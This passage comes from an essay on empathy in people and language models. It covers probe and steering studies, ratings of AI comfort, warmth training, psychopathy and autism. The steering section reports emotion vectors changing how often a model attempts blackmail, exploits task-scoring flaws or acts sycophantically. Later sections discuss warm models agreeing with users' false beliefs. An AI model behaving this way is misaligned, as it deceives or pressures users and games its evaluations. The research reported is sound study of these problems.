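Researchers interviewed by IEEE Spectrum about that study doubted both the models' results and the human results they were compared with. Natalie Shapira wondered whether the models had memorised the answers. She also noted that paid online participants don't always do their best, which would make the models look better than they should.

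Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so Ullman's results don't show that current models would make the same mistakes. But a current model that answers his transparent-bag question correctly may not have reasoned its way to the answer, because his examples have been public since 2023 and later models may have learned from them. The same can happen with any published variation, so researchers who want to test reasoning have to keep writing new ones or keep their tests private.

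### Asking a model how it feels

Williams and Rosman also gave their models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they have certain feelings about others. GPT-4o scored 14 and the other two leading models about 12, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 44.5. Five of the eleven models scored zero. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have much less affective empathy than people.

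The scores of zero are suspicious. The questionnaire has 16 statements, each worth up to 4 points, and half of them describe indifference, so agreeing with those lowers the score. A respondent who answered "never" to every statement would get 32 points. To get zero, a model would have to say that it is never moved by other people and always indifferent to them. More likely, these models refused to answer or gave answers that didn't fit the scale, and received no points. Even GPT-4o's score of 14 is far below the 32 it would have received for answering "never" throughout.

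*Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* tested the same three leading models. It instructed each one to "pretend to be a human subject" in a psychological experiment, then asked how pleasant a picture was and how the picture made it feel. As the title indicates, the models' ratings were much like people's. Neither these role-played ratings nor the models' low scores on the Toronto questionnaire show whether the models have feelings.

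When people fill in a questionnaire, researchers assume that they have feelings to report and that those feelings influence their answers. This is reasonable, even though people often describe themselves wrongly, as Nisbett and Bellows found. It is unclear whether the same assumption holds for a model. Its answers depend on how people write about feelings, on the instructions in the prompt and on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. A company could probably raise its model's score to 60 with a little extra training, and the higher score would reflect that training.

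Schlegel's team are more cautious in *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, where they write that affective empathy "may remain out of reach" for current systems. They may be right, but none of these tests measures affective empathy.

### Emotions inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They gave it 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. One of the "sad" descriptions comes from someone who has just lost a job and needs the paycheck. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, and the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the emotion from that list.

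The best probe, which used a layer not quite halfway through the model, was right 63.6% of the time on descriptions it had not seen, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that used only which words appeared in the description was right 54.6% of the time, so the model's internal numbers added about nine percentage points. They helped to separate "devastated" from "sad" but not "afraid" from "terrified".

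Bollepally and colleagues then looked at whether the emotion carries over into the model's reply. Their paper calls this second stage "affective empathy", by which they mean producing a suitable response, not sharing a feeling. For each emotion *e*, they averaged the model's internal numbers over all the descriptions with that label, and subtracted the average over all ten emotions:

direction for *e* = average for *e* − average for all emotions

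They could then score any piece of text by how closely it matched that direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Users' messages averaged 0.239 and the model's replies averaged 0.125. The reply scored lower than the user's message in 77% of the 200 exchanges. The score fell most for anger and fury, but rose for gratitude.

A falling score isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reply to a furious person is usually not furious. The researchers accept this, and also suggest that training may have given the model a preference for cheerful language. The labels are also a problem, because they describe the whole episode, while the model was given only the user's opening message. One "furious" message reads, in full, "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." One "grateful" message says only that the writer's car broke down on the way to work. Presumably something happened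 to the cake and somebody helped with the car, but the model wasn't given that information. Only about half of the messages matched their own label better than the other nine.

The study is also purely correlational, and a probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. The researchers report that while the model was replying, its attention (the weight it places on each earlier word) was 1.89 times as high for emotional words in the message as for other words. They acknowledge that this doesn't show those words shaped the reply. Testing that would require altering the representation and seeing what changes.

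### What happened when researchers altered the representations

Sofroniew and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. For each of 171 emotions, they had it write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing that emotion, then used the same kind of subtraction to compute a direction, which they call an emotion vector. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the chance that a vector captured something other than its emotion.

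The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that their dog had died that morning and asked what to do with his things, the "sad" vector became more active, although the message named no emotion. In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers varied only the dose. The vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

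They then presented the model with pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose one from each pair. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

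To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers added them while the model was reading about half of the activities, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over an alternative half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, those that had correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also changed them most. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also affect how often the model attempts blackmail, exploits flaws in how a task is scored, or tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests (sycophancy).

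These representations therefore affect the model's behavior, which the probe study could not establish. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" to mean that an internal representation of an emotion causes the model to behave as a person with that emotion might. They state that this does not imply that the model feels anything, and that the mechanism may be quite unlike the human one. The Luo Lab at Stanford, commenting on the work, considers it debatable whether such computations can teach us anything about the computations in biological brains.

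The "afraid" vector's role is closer to that of the *concept* of fear, which a calm listener also uses to understand that a friend is afraid, than to that of fear itself. Someone who follows Lewis in defining mental states by their causes and effects might object that a state seems to have some claim to be called fear if dangerous situations activate it and it makes a system act frightened. But the vector has the wrong causes for fear. It becomes active when a user writes that somebody is breaking into their apartment, and would do so for a frightened character in a story. The researchers found that the vectors don't by themselves indicate whose emotion they represent. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the assistant's neural activity, although the model can use earlier parts of the conversation to work out who felt what.

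Steering cannot show whether the model also feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing a character. Making an author think harder about fear would probably make the character behave more fearfully, whether or not the author was afraid.

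## What makes a response appropriate

A listener who has worked out that a friend is sad still has to decide what to say. Cognitive accounts include this second step in empathy, but most require only an "appropriate" response and leave the word unexplained. Psychotherapists have thought harder than most people about what makes a response appropriate, because a therapist who understands a client but can't convey that understanding is of little help.

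### From understanding to being understood

*The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides an empathic exchange into three phases. First the listener takes in what the other person is feeling, then the listener expresses that understanding, and then the other person becomes aware that the listener understands. What that person says next usually gives some clue to whether they felt understood, and the cycle starts again.

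*The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) describes an empathy cycle in which the other person's experience first comes alive in the listener's mind, though the listener never loses track of whose experience it is. This first phase involves more than a correct inference, but a cognitive account can keep the cycle and make inference its first phase.

Each phase can go wrong on its own. The listener may understand that the friend is frightened about the rent but not like to interrupt because she is talking so fast. When the lunch hour ends, the friend goes back to work thinking that nobody understood. Barrett-Lennard gives similar examples from therapy, where the therapist may also be unsure how to put the understanding into words. Alternatively, the listener may say "That must be frightening", which is accurate and kindly meant, but the friend hears it as doubt about whether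 she can cope.

The first phase can also fail while the others seem to succeed. A listener who is thinking about a deadline can say "That sounds really hard" out of habit, and the friend may feel understood. Barrett-Lennard doesn't count this as expressed empathy, because the listener has no inner understanding to express, but the friend can't tell that from the words. Research on chatbots has the same problem, because people who rate a reply as empathic are describing how it came across, and their ratings don't show whether the model inferred anything about them.

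Because of this "slippage", Barrett-Lennard expected measures of the different phases to correlate weakly, and he reports that they do. Judges' ratings of how well therapists express empathy correlate only weakly, and sometimes not at all, with clients' reports of feeling understood. Therapists' ratings of their own understanding match clients' reports only slightly better. He doesn't think poor questionnaires explain this, since the measures are reliable.

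*Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found much the same in medicine. Clinicians' and patients' ratings of the clinician's empathy correlated at only 0.12. Patients who saw more empathy were less anxious afterwards and more satisfied, while the clinicians' own ratings predicted neither. This doesn't establish that only the third phase matters, because patients also reported their own anxiety and satisfaction, and someone who leaves a consultation relieved may rate everything about it generously.

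The friend's next remark is the listener's best protection against slippage. According to *Discursive angles on the relationship in psychotherapy*, researchers who study therapy as conversation describe empathy as a sequence in which one person tells of a trouble, the other openly shows an understanding of it, and the first confirms or rejects that understanding. They generally don't count interpreting the trouble, arguing with it or sympathising as empathic moves. On their view, telling the friend that she will soon find something better is not empathy, even if it is true.

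Barrett-Lennard is less strict about the form a response takes. He thinks restating what someone has said works well when it comes from real understanding, but an image can also work, or a question that only someone who had understood would think to ask. A parent who picks up a distressed child responds without restating anything. He concludes that nobody can reduce empathy to a formula for action.

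### Choosing between replies

A formula can still help to show what the choice depends on. The listener has some idea of how likely each state of mind is, and some idea of how well each reply would go down in each state. Decision theory combines the two in a simple rule, which is to pick the reply with the highest total, over all the states, of

P(state | evidence) × value(reply, state)

The friend's flat answer and averted eyes at the lunch had raised the probability that she was sad to 0.89. Suppose the listener is choosing between acknowledging the loss and trying to cheer her up. The values below are invented, like the probabilities. Acknowledging the loss has a high value if she is sad and does little harm if she is content. Trying to cheer her up is pleasant if she is content but makes things worse if she is sad.

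| Reply | Value if she is sad | Value if she is content | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the loss | 8 | 3 | 0.89 × 8 + 0.11 × 3 = 7.45 |
| Cheer her up | −4 | 6 | 0.89 × (−4) + 0.11 × 6 = −2.90 |

Acknowledging the loss is better by a wide margin. If *p* is the chance that she is sad, acknowledging the loss is worth 3 + 5*p* and cheering her up is worth 6 − 10*p*, so acknowledging it is better whenever *p* is above 0.2. Even a listener who thinks she is probably content could do better to acknowledge the loss, because a cheerful remark does so much harm if she is sad.

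A rough reading of a person's feelings is therefore often good enough. Two listeners who put the chance that she is sad at 0.3 and 0.9 would say the same thing. But two listeners who agree exactly about how she feels may reply differently if one of them believes that sad people need cheering up. Reading her feelings more accurately won't correct that listener, whose mistake is about what helps.

The listener could also ask her how she feels about leaving. Suppose asking is worth 6 whether she is sad or content, because it seldom goes badly but is never quite the best response to either feeling. Asking is then better than acknowledging whenever the chance that she is sad is below 0.6. A listener who knew that she had hoped to leave with a pay-off, and so put the chance at 0.59, should ask, though the difference is small (6 against 5.95). This supports the clinical advice to check one's understanding,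 which matters most when the evidence is mixed.

Nobody assumes that people do these calculations in everyday life. The more serious limitation is that the rule takes the values as given, when most disagreement about appropriate responses is about what those values should measure.

### Matching, pleasing and helping

Suppose the friend does get angry a week later. She writes an email telling her manager what she thinks of him and reads it out over the phone. "You sound furious" would match her emotion. She might most welcome the reply "Send it, he deserves it." A reminder that she needs a reference from him may do her the most good.

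People call a response appropriate when it fits the emotion, when the recipient welcomes it, or when it does the recipient good. One reply often meets all three standards, and a tactful friend would probably mention the anger first and the reference second. But the standards can conflict, and they need different evidence. An observer who knows what the recipient feels can judge whether a reply fits, but only she can say whether she welcomes it. It may take weeks to become clear whether the reply did her good, and she may never find out.

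Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"*, a paper opposing empathetic chatbots, that designers have confused these standards. Many systems try to soothe painful emotions and amplify pleasant ones. But when a boss passes over the best candidate because of her gender, anger helps a person recognize that something is wrong and may move them to complain. Calming them down makes them feel better but does not address the injustice.

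Matching an emotion isn't always right either, because emotions can themselves be mistaken. Curry and Cercas Curry distinguish several ways this happens. Fear is unfitting when there is no danger. Fitting fear can still be unreasonable, as when someone dreads tsunamis because she thinks they cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman may be fitting and reasonable, but showing it is imprudent. Delight in another person's pain is open to moral objection. They add that a good friend considers the person's character as well as the situation, and may encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for herself or play down the pride of someone inclined to arrogance.

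They conclude from this that regulating emotions has no place in conversational AI. They argue partly that such systems can't identify emotions, which is hard to maintain now that language models do so well on written tests of emotion understanding. The rest of their argument holds even for a model that identifies emotions perfectly, since knowing that someone is angry does not settle whether she should stay angry. But their argument does not support so broad a conclusion. A chatbot that answers a grieving person with a list of funeral directors also affects how that person feels, so a designer who leaves out sympathy is still choosing how to affect the user's feelings. They also accept that validating emotions may be useful in psychotherapy and education.

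### How people rate replies from language models

Most experiments on chatbots measure something close to the second standard, often by asking bystanders instead of recipients. In the best-known early study, John Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from the discussion site Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and also judged them more empathic (recounted in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). ChatGPT's answers were considerably longer, and the physicians may have been short of time.

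*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison and found that the average empathy rating was 0.56 standard deviations higher for chatbots' answers than for physicians' (Cohen's *d* = 0.56). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a chatbot's answer would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a physician's about 65% of the time.

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared GPT-4 with stronger competition than busy doctors. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. Some of the human replies came from the five most compassionate writers in a group of ten, and others from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Across four studies with 556 participants, readers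 rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew which were which. However, the volunteers had trained to talk to callers on the telephone. Writing a single message to a fictional person kept them from using many of their skills, such as noticing when a caller hesitates and asking about it.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, compared human-written and GPT-4 advice to a friend facing a break-up. They used the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human. In experiments with 641 and 500 participants, readers rated GPT-4's advice higher in overall quality (*d* = 0.41 and 0.53) and agreed more strongly that its author had detected the friend's emotional state (*d* = 0.50 and 0.68).

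GPT-4 had no such lead on what the researchers call "emotional empathy". They asked readers whether the author seemed to have experienced similar emotions or situations, so the measure concerns readers' impressions and not affective empathy itself. Festor and colleagues take the result as support for the view that machines will fail at this part of empathy in principle. But readers gave the human authors no clear advantage either, and one would expect an advantage if the presence or absence of human feeling showed in the writing.

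The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes psychologist Mark Thornton's explanation for the models' success. When many people guess an animal's weight, their average guess is usually better than most of the individual ones because their errors cancel out. A language model has learned from many people comforting one another, and Thornton thinks its replies similarly average out individual clumsiness. If he is right, such replies should please most people most of the time. They should work less well for the friend who is secretly relieved, but experiments that average over many readers would mostly hide that failure.

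### What changes when people know it is AI

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their response to it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional experiences and received a reply. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written it. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading it. Participants in that group who suspected that the other person had used AI gave lower ratings.

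*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that when the researchers had the model focus on showing that it understood, participants gave almost the same ratings whether they believed a human or an AI had written the reply. When the model focused on sharing the feeling or on caring, participants preferred the reply if they believed a human had written it. People apparently accept "you sound hurt and scared" from a machine more readily than "I feel for you".

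The label effect on empathy was *d* = 0.34 in the first of these studies. Zhao (2025) found *d* = 0.47 in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a Stanford student project with a newer model and 272 participants. The project has not been peer reviewed, and the group averages in its text differ from those in its statistical output, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

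| Study | Lead of AI-written text (*d*) | Loss from the AI label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* | 0.56 (empathy) | Large, on a different measure |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 0.41 (quality) | Not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 0.53 (quality) | 0.26 (quality) |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Not compared | 0.34 (empathy) |
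| Zhao | Not compared | 0.47 (empathy) |

Festor and colleagues present their experiments as a challenge to the label effect, but their results are less clear than that. In the first experiment, the AI label produced the lowest average on all four questions, for human and AI texts alike, but the differences didn't meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The researchers also had to exclude nearly a third of the original participants, who couldn't remember which label they had seen. When they made the label more prominent in the second experiment, it lowered ratings of quality and of emotional empathy (*d* = 0.21). Their participants were also reading advice meant for somebody else. People may well care more about the author when the trouble is their own, as it was in the studies by Rubin and colleagues.

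Labeling a response as human or AI changes how much a person welcomes it, but not how well it fits their emotion, since the words are the same. Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, has argued since 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy.

People's choices fit the label effect better than their ratings of AI text do. Wenger and colleagues had participants imagine a painful situation, such as arriving to visit a father who had died in his sleep, and then choose a reply from one of two decks, accurately labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose the human deck more often, but when they chose AI, they rated its replies higher and said they felt more heard. Self-selection could explain part of that gap, because people who pick the AI deck may already like AI or want something it does well. Some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait for a human who would read their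 story and send no reply, a preference that ratings of a reply's words could not capture.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and finds the same pattern. People rate AI text as more empathic, rate it lower when they think it is AI, and still prefer empathy from humans. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may write better replies, but that would not necessarily make people want comfort from them.

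### Whether the reply does any good

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers judge empathy by its effect on the recipient, and leaves aside whether the machine really has any. This fits the cancer study, in which the patients' view predicted how they felt afterwards. But the effect could be that the recipient feels cared for or that her life goes better, and nearly all the experiments measure whether she feels cared for.

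Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) come closer to measuring the second. In six studies with 3,341 participants, people worried less about being judged when support came from AI than when it came from a human, and this improved their well-being after minor setbacks. For example, someone may find it easier to tell an AI about an embarrassing mistake at work because it won't think less of them. These findings may not apply to a major setback such as losing a job, and feeling better soon after a conversation doesn't necessarily mean being better off a month later.

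Some of the benefit may come from telling someone about one's emotions rather than from the reply. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite research in which people benefited from talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. If telling someone is what helps, a chatbot could do some good with ordinary replies, as long as they keep the person talking.

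Inzlicht and colleagues also worry about empathy that is unlimited and uncritical. A chatbot might validate a user's wish to exploit people close to them, and the user would find it very understanding. Thornton and Ong raise a similar concern about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In terms of the decision rule, such a chatbot may have understood the user perfectly, but its values measure approval when they should measure benefit. Developers who train a model on users' ratings risk building in this fault, because people rate a reply when they read it, before they have acted on it.

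In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of training language models directly for warmth. They further trained five models of different sizes on replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They compared the warm versions with the originals on tasks with checkable answers, including factual questions, medical questions and questions that invite a conspiracy theory. They report error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher for the warm versions, even though these did about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability.

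The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user said they were sad. If someone has just lost her job and wrongly believes that she can't claim any benefits, a kind reply that agrees with her will fit her mood, but she may then miss out on the money.

Any extra training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained models to sound colder. These models didn't lose accuracy in the same way, which suggests that the warmth caused the loss. Sofroniew and colleagues found that altering emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed how sycophantic it was, so the connection between emotional tone and agreement may not be specific to one training method.

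The experiment leaves open the possibility that a model can be both kind and accurate. People learn to deliver bad news gently, and the rewritten replies in the training data were supposed to keep their content. The models seem to have learned more than the tone, perhaps because people who write warmly are often also agreeing. An obvious remedy would be to train models on warm replies that correct the user, and to test them on users who are both upset and mistaken. Testing warmth and accuracy separately would miss the problem, because a model can pass both tests and still agree with a sad user who is wrong.

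## Why understanding someone does not guarantee caring about them

The rule for choosing a reply weights how good the reply would be in each possible state of mind by how likely that state is. It works just as well for someone who wants to exploit the friend. Suppose the person opposite her is selling a career-coaching course that she can't afford and doesn't need. The seller has noticed the same averted eyes and also puts the chance that she is sad at 0.89, but scores each reply by profit instead of her welfare.

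These figures are also invented. A pitch that plays on her fear of never working again earns the seller an average of $500 if she is sad, but loses $100 if she is content, because she complains to the company. An ordinary pitch earns $100 if she is sad and $200 if she is content. If the probability that she is sad is 0.89, the frightening pitch is worth $434 on average and the ordinary one $111.

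Reading people more accurately makes the seller more dangerous. If three in ten customers are sad and the seller can't tell which, the seller earns the most by giving everyone the ordinary pitch, for an average profit of $170. A seller who reads every customer perfectly can use the frightening pitch only on the sad ones, which raises the average to $290, and all of the extra $120 comes from the sad customers.

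The seller might well start with the same words as a good listener. "That sounds frightening" accurately describes the customer's situation, so she would be right to feel understood, and it makes her more willing to hear what the seller says next.

The seller's understanding of the friend doesn't count as empathy under the definitions of Hojat and colleagues, who require an intention to help, or Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright, who require an appropriate emotion. But neither definition explains why one person who understands the friend wants to help her and another wants her money.

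Some philosophers think understanding can motivate by itself. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that people who fully recognise others as just as real as themselves will see another person's pain as a reason to relieve it, even without further desire or sympathy. But this recognition involves more than knowing that someone is in pain, so his argument does not show that such knowledge alone motivates people to help. Whether real people can understand others well and remain unmoved is an empirical question.

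### Psychopathy

The psychologist James Blair has argued that psychopathy, a personality condition marked by callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, impairs affective empathy but leaves cognitive empathy intact. On his account, most people learn not to hurt others partly because they find others' fear and sadness unpleasant. This learning fails in psychopathy because the amygdala and part of the prefrontal cortex respond weakly to such distress, but the ability to work out what others are thinking remains. In 1997, Blair and his colleagues reported that people with psychopathy had weaker skin responses than others to images of distress, but not to threatening images. His theory would also explain how someone so callous can be a successful con artist.

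*The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* (Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim about cognitive empathy on 204 inmates of a Spanish prison. A researcher interviewed each inmate and scored them on the standard 20-item psychopathy checklist. The inmates then looked at 36 photographs showing only a person's eyes and chose which of four words best described each person's state of mind.

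Checklist scores had almost no correlation with scores on the eyes test (r = 0.087, p = 0.215). If there were no link, a correlation at least that far from zero would still turn up in about a fifth of such studies. Scores on a second psychopathy measure had a correlation of 0.001 with the eyes test. Inmates with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle did slightly better on the test, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, since younger inmates did better in general.

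Flórez and colleagues conclude that psychopathy neither improves nor worsens cognitive empathy, but a sample of 204 people is too small to establish this. Their result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.05 to 0.22 (95% confidence interval). Some researchers also think the eyes test measures emotion recognition more than the ability to reason about minds. The test shows only still photographs of eyes, without the movement, face or situation that people see in real life.

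Two meta-analyses found deficits in both kinds of empathy. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined 72 articles covering 15,016 participants, who had completed either the same empathy questionnaire or one about understanding their own emotions. People with more psychopathic traits reported less empathic concern (r = −0.29), less perspective taking (r = −0.22) and slightly less personal distress (r = −0.14). *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) included a wider range of measures and 142,692 people, and found standardised differences of −0.40 for affective empathy and −0.22 for cognitive empathy, which correspond to correlations of roughly −0.20 and −0.11.

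These results contradict the claim that psychopathy leaves cognitive empathy untouched, but the questionnaires are a weak test of it. The perspective-taking questions ask whether people *try* to see things from another side, for example in an argument. A con artist could truthfully answer "rarely" and still be very good at seeing another person's side when money is involved. Some psychopathy items also resemble items on the empathy questionnaire, which Burghart and Mier acknowledge could inflate the correlations.

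Dishonest answers may distort the results in the other direction. In the six samples where clinicians used the checklist, scores for its manipulative and callous traits correlated at only −0.02 with self-reported concern. The estimate is very imprecise, but people who score high on lying and manipulation may not accurately report how much they care.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled only tests with right and wrong answers, excluding self-reports of empathy. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (r = −0.126), whether the tests were about thoughts or feelings. In samples only from prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was similar (−0.107) but not statistically significant. Song and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 388 participants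 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the Spanish study was too small to detect it reliably.

| Source | Measure of empathy | Understanding others | Feeling or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flórez and colleagues | Eyes test | r = 0.087 | Not measured |
| Burghart and Mier | One questionnaire | r = −0.22 | r = −0.29 |
| *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* | Various | g = −0.22 | g = −0.40 |
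| Song and colleagues | Tests with right answers | r = −0.126 | Not measured |

(Here *g* is a difference in standard deviations, so it is not on the same scale as *r*.)

A correlation of −0.126 is small. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people would do worse on the test about 54% of the time. Psychopathy therefore seems to slightly reduce how well people understand others, and to reduce how much they care about them somewhat more. Blair is right that callous people can often read others about as well as anyone else, but the claim as stated is too strong.

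The 2022 meta-analysis of 142,692 people found the opposite pattern in groups selected for antisocial behaviour rather than for psychopathic traits, with a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (−0.43) than in affective empathy (−0.11). Many people who break the law may therefore have more trouble reading others than feeling for them. This could explain some of the disagreement about psychopathy, since the checklist counts antisocial behaviour as part of the condition.

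The traits that make up psychopathy relate to empathy in different ways. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, surveyed 515 people from the general population. Those high in meanness reported less cognitive and affective empathy. Those high in boldness (fearless, persuasive and socially dominant) reported better cognitive empathy but less affective empathy, although bold people may simply be more confident that they understand others.

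### Being able to empathise and doing it

Most of these tests instruct people to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, an instruction nobody gives in everyday life. Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, argue from the available studies that people with psychopathy can usually take another person's perspective when told to, but tend not to do so spontaneously.

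Lindsey Drayton and colleagues showed prisoners pictures of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which the figure could not see. When prisoners had to say how many dots the figure could see, those high in psychopathy did as well as the others. On other trials, the prisoners had to say how many dots they could see themselves. Most people are slower at this when the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they take in its point of view even when it is irrelevant. Prisoners high in psychopathy slowed down less.

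Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a comparison group while they watched clips of hands being hurt, and again while they experienced what happened in the clips. In the comparison group, watching pain and experiencing it produced overlapping brain activity. The offenders showed much less overlap when they simply watched, but the difference between the groups shrank when the researchers told everyone to empathise with the person in the clip.

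The study was small, and brain activity that resembles the response to one's own pain does not show that someone cares, or even that they have understood correctly. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that these offenders cannot respond to other people's pain. Burghart and Mier describe a similar finding from 22 parolees, whose brains responded more strongly to pictures of people in pain when researchers told them to increase their concern.

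One explanation is that people with psychopathy can empathise but usually see no reason to. Another is that they have trouble attending to several things at once, so they miss another person's feelings unless those feelings matter to their goals. Both explanations fit the con artist, who has a strong reason to attend to the victim's hopes and fears.

On either explanation, motive affects both whether people try to understand someone and what they do with that understanding. Ickes's research on ordinary people suggests the same, since men came closer to women's accuracy when they were paid for correct answers. A listener who doesn't care about the friend may never wonder why she has gone quiet.

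Chang and colleagues suggest teaching people with psychopathy to attend deliberately to faces and situations. They think this could lead these people to behave more considerately, even if it doesn't give them normal empathy. The training might help someone who hurts others through inattention, but it could also make someone who enjoys deceiving people better at it.

Alexithymia, or trouble reading one's own feelings, may also contribute to a lack of empathy. In *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024) found that alexithymia statistically accounted for about a quarter of the link between psychopathy and low empathy in 315 members of the public. They measured everything by questionnaire at the same time, so the result can't show that alexithymia causes the lack of empathy.

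### Autism and the double empathy problem

Researchers have often made the reverse claim about autism, that it impairs cognitive empathy and spares affective empathy. The idea that autistic people have trouble understanding minds goes back to a 1985 study by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* They tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing preschoolers on a simplified version of the story about Maxi and his chocolate. In their version, a doll called Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and another doll moves it to a box while she is away.

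Twenty-three of the 27 typically developing children correctly pointed to the basket, as did 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children did. All the children remembered where the marble had been and knew where it was now, and the autistic children had a higher average mental age than the other groups. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that the autistic children had a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs.

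Four of the autistic children passed, so the difficulty isn't universal, and later research found that autistic children are more likely to pass as their language improves. Deaf children who learn to sign late also tend to fail false-belief tasks, so failure can reflect how much conversation a child has experienced. The task also doesn't measure whether the children would care if Sally were upset. In a 1999 study, Blair found that autistic children's skin responses to pictures of distressed people were much like those of other children. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues (2008) found that adults with Asperger's syndrome were worse than a comparison group at identifying what people in photographs felt, but reported about as much concern for them.

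Some studies find atypical emotional responses in autistic people, and alexithymia may explain some of these findings. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many don't have it. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) found that the brain's response to another person's pain varied with alexithymia, not with autism. Researchers who don't measure the two separately may therefore attribute to autism a difference that comes from alexithymia.

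In 2012 the British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because their experiences and ways of expressing themselves differ. He objects to treating this misunderstanding as a defect in one of the people involved. Non-autistic people also misread autistic people, but they aren't diagnosed with a disorder for it.

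The Bayesian account of mindreading makes this easy to understand. In the earlier example, a sad person was five times as likely as a content one to look away, which raised the chance that the friend was sad from 0.61 to 0.89. If the friend is autistic and looks away just as often when she is content, the chance should stay at 0.61. A listener who applies the usual likelihoods will wrongly raise it to 0.89. She may make similar mistakes about the listener, because she learned what averted eyes mean from her own experience.

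Some evidence suggests that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic adults move triangles to depict states of mind. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the animations that autistic people had made. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had groups of eight pass a story from person to person. All-autistic groups passed on as much of it as all-non-autistic groups, while mixed groups lost more. But in 2025, Crompton and her team published a larger study, with 311 participants, that found no such disadvantage for mixed groups.

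Milton's objection is a good reason not to judge autistic people's empathy only by how well they read non-autistic people. But it doesn't explain the 1985 result very well, because Sally is a doll and a child doesn't have to read her expression to know that she didn't see the marble move. Some autistic people may both find it hard to keep track of other people's beliefs and be misread by them.

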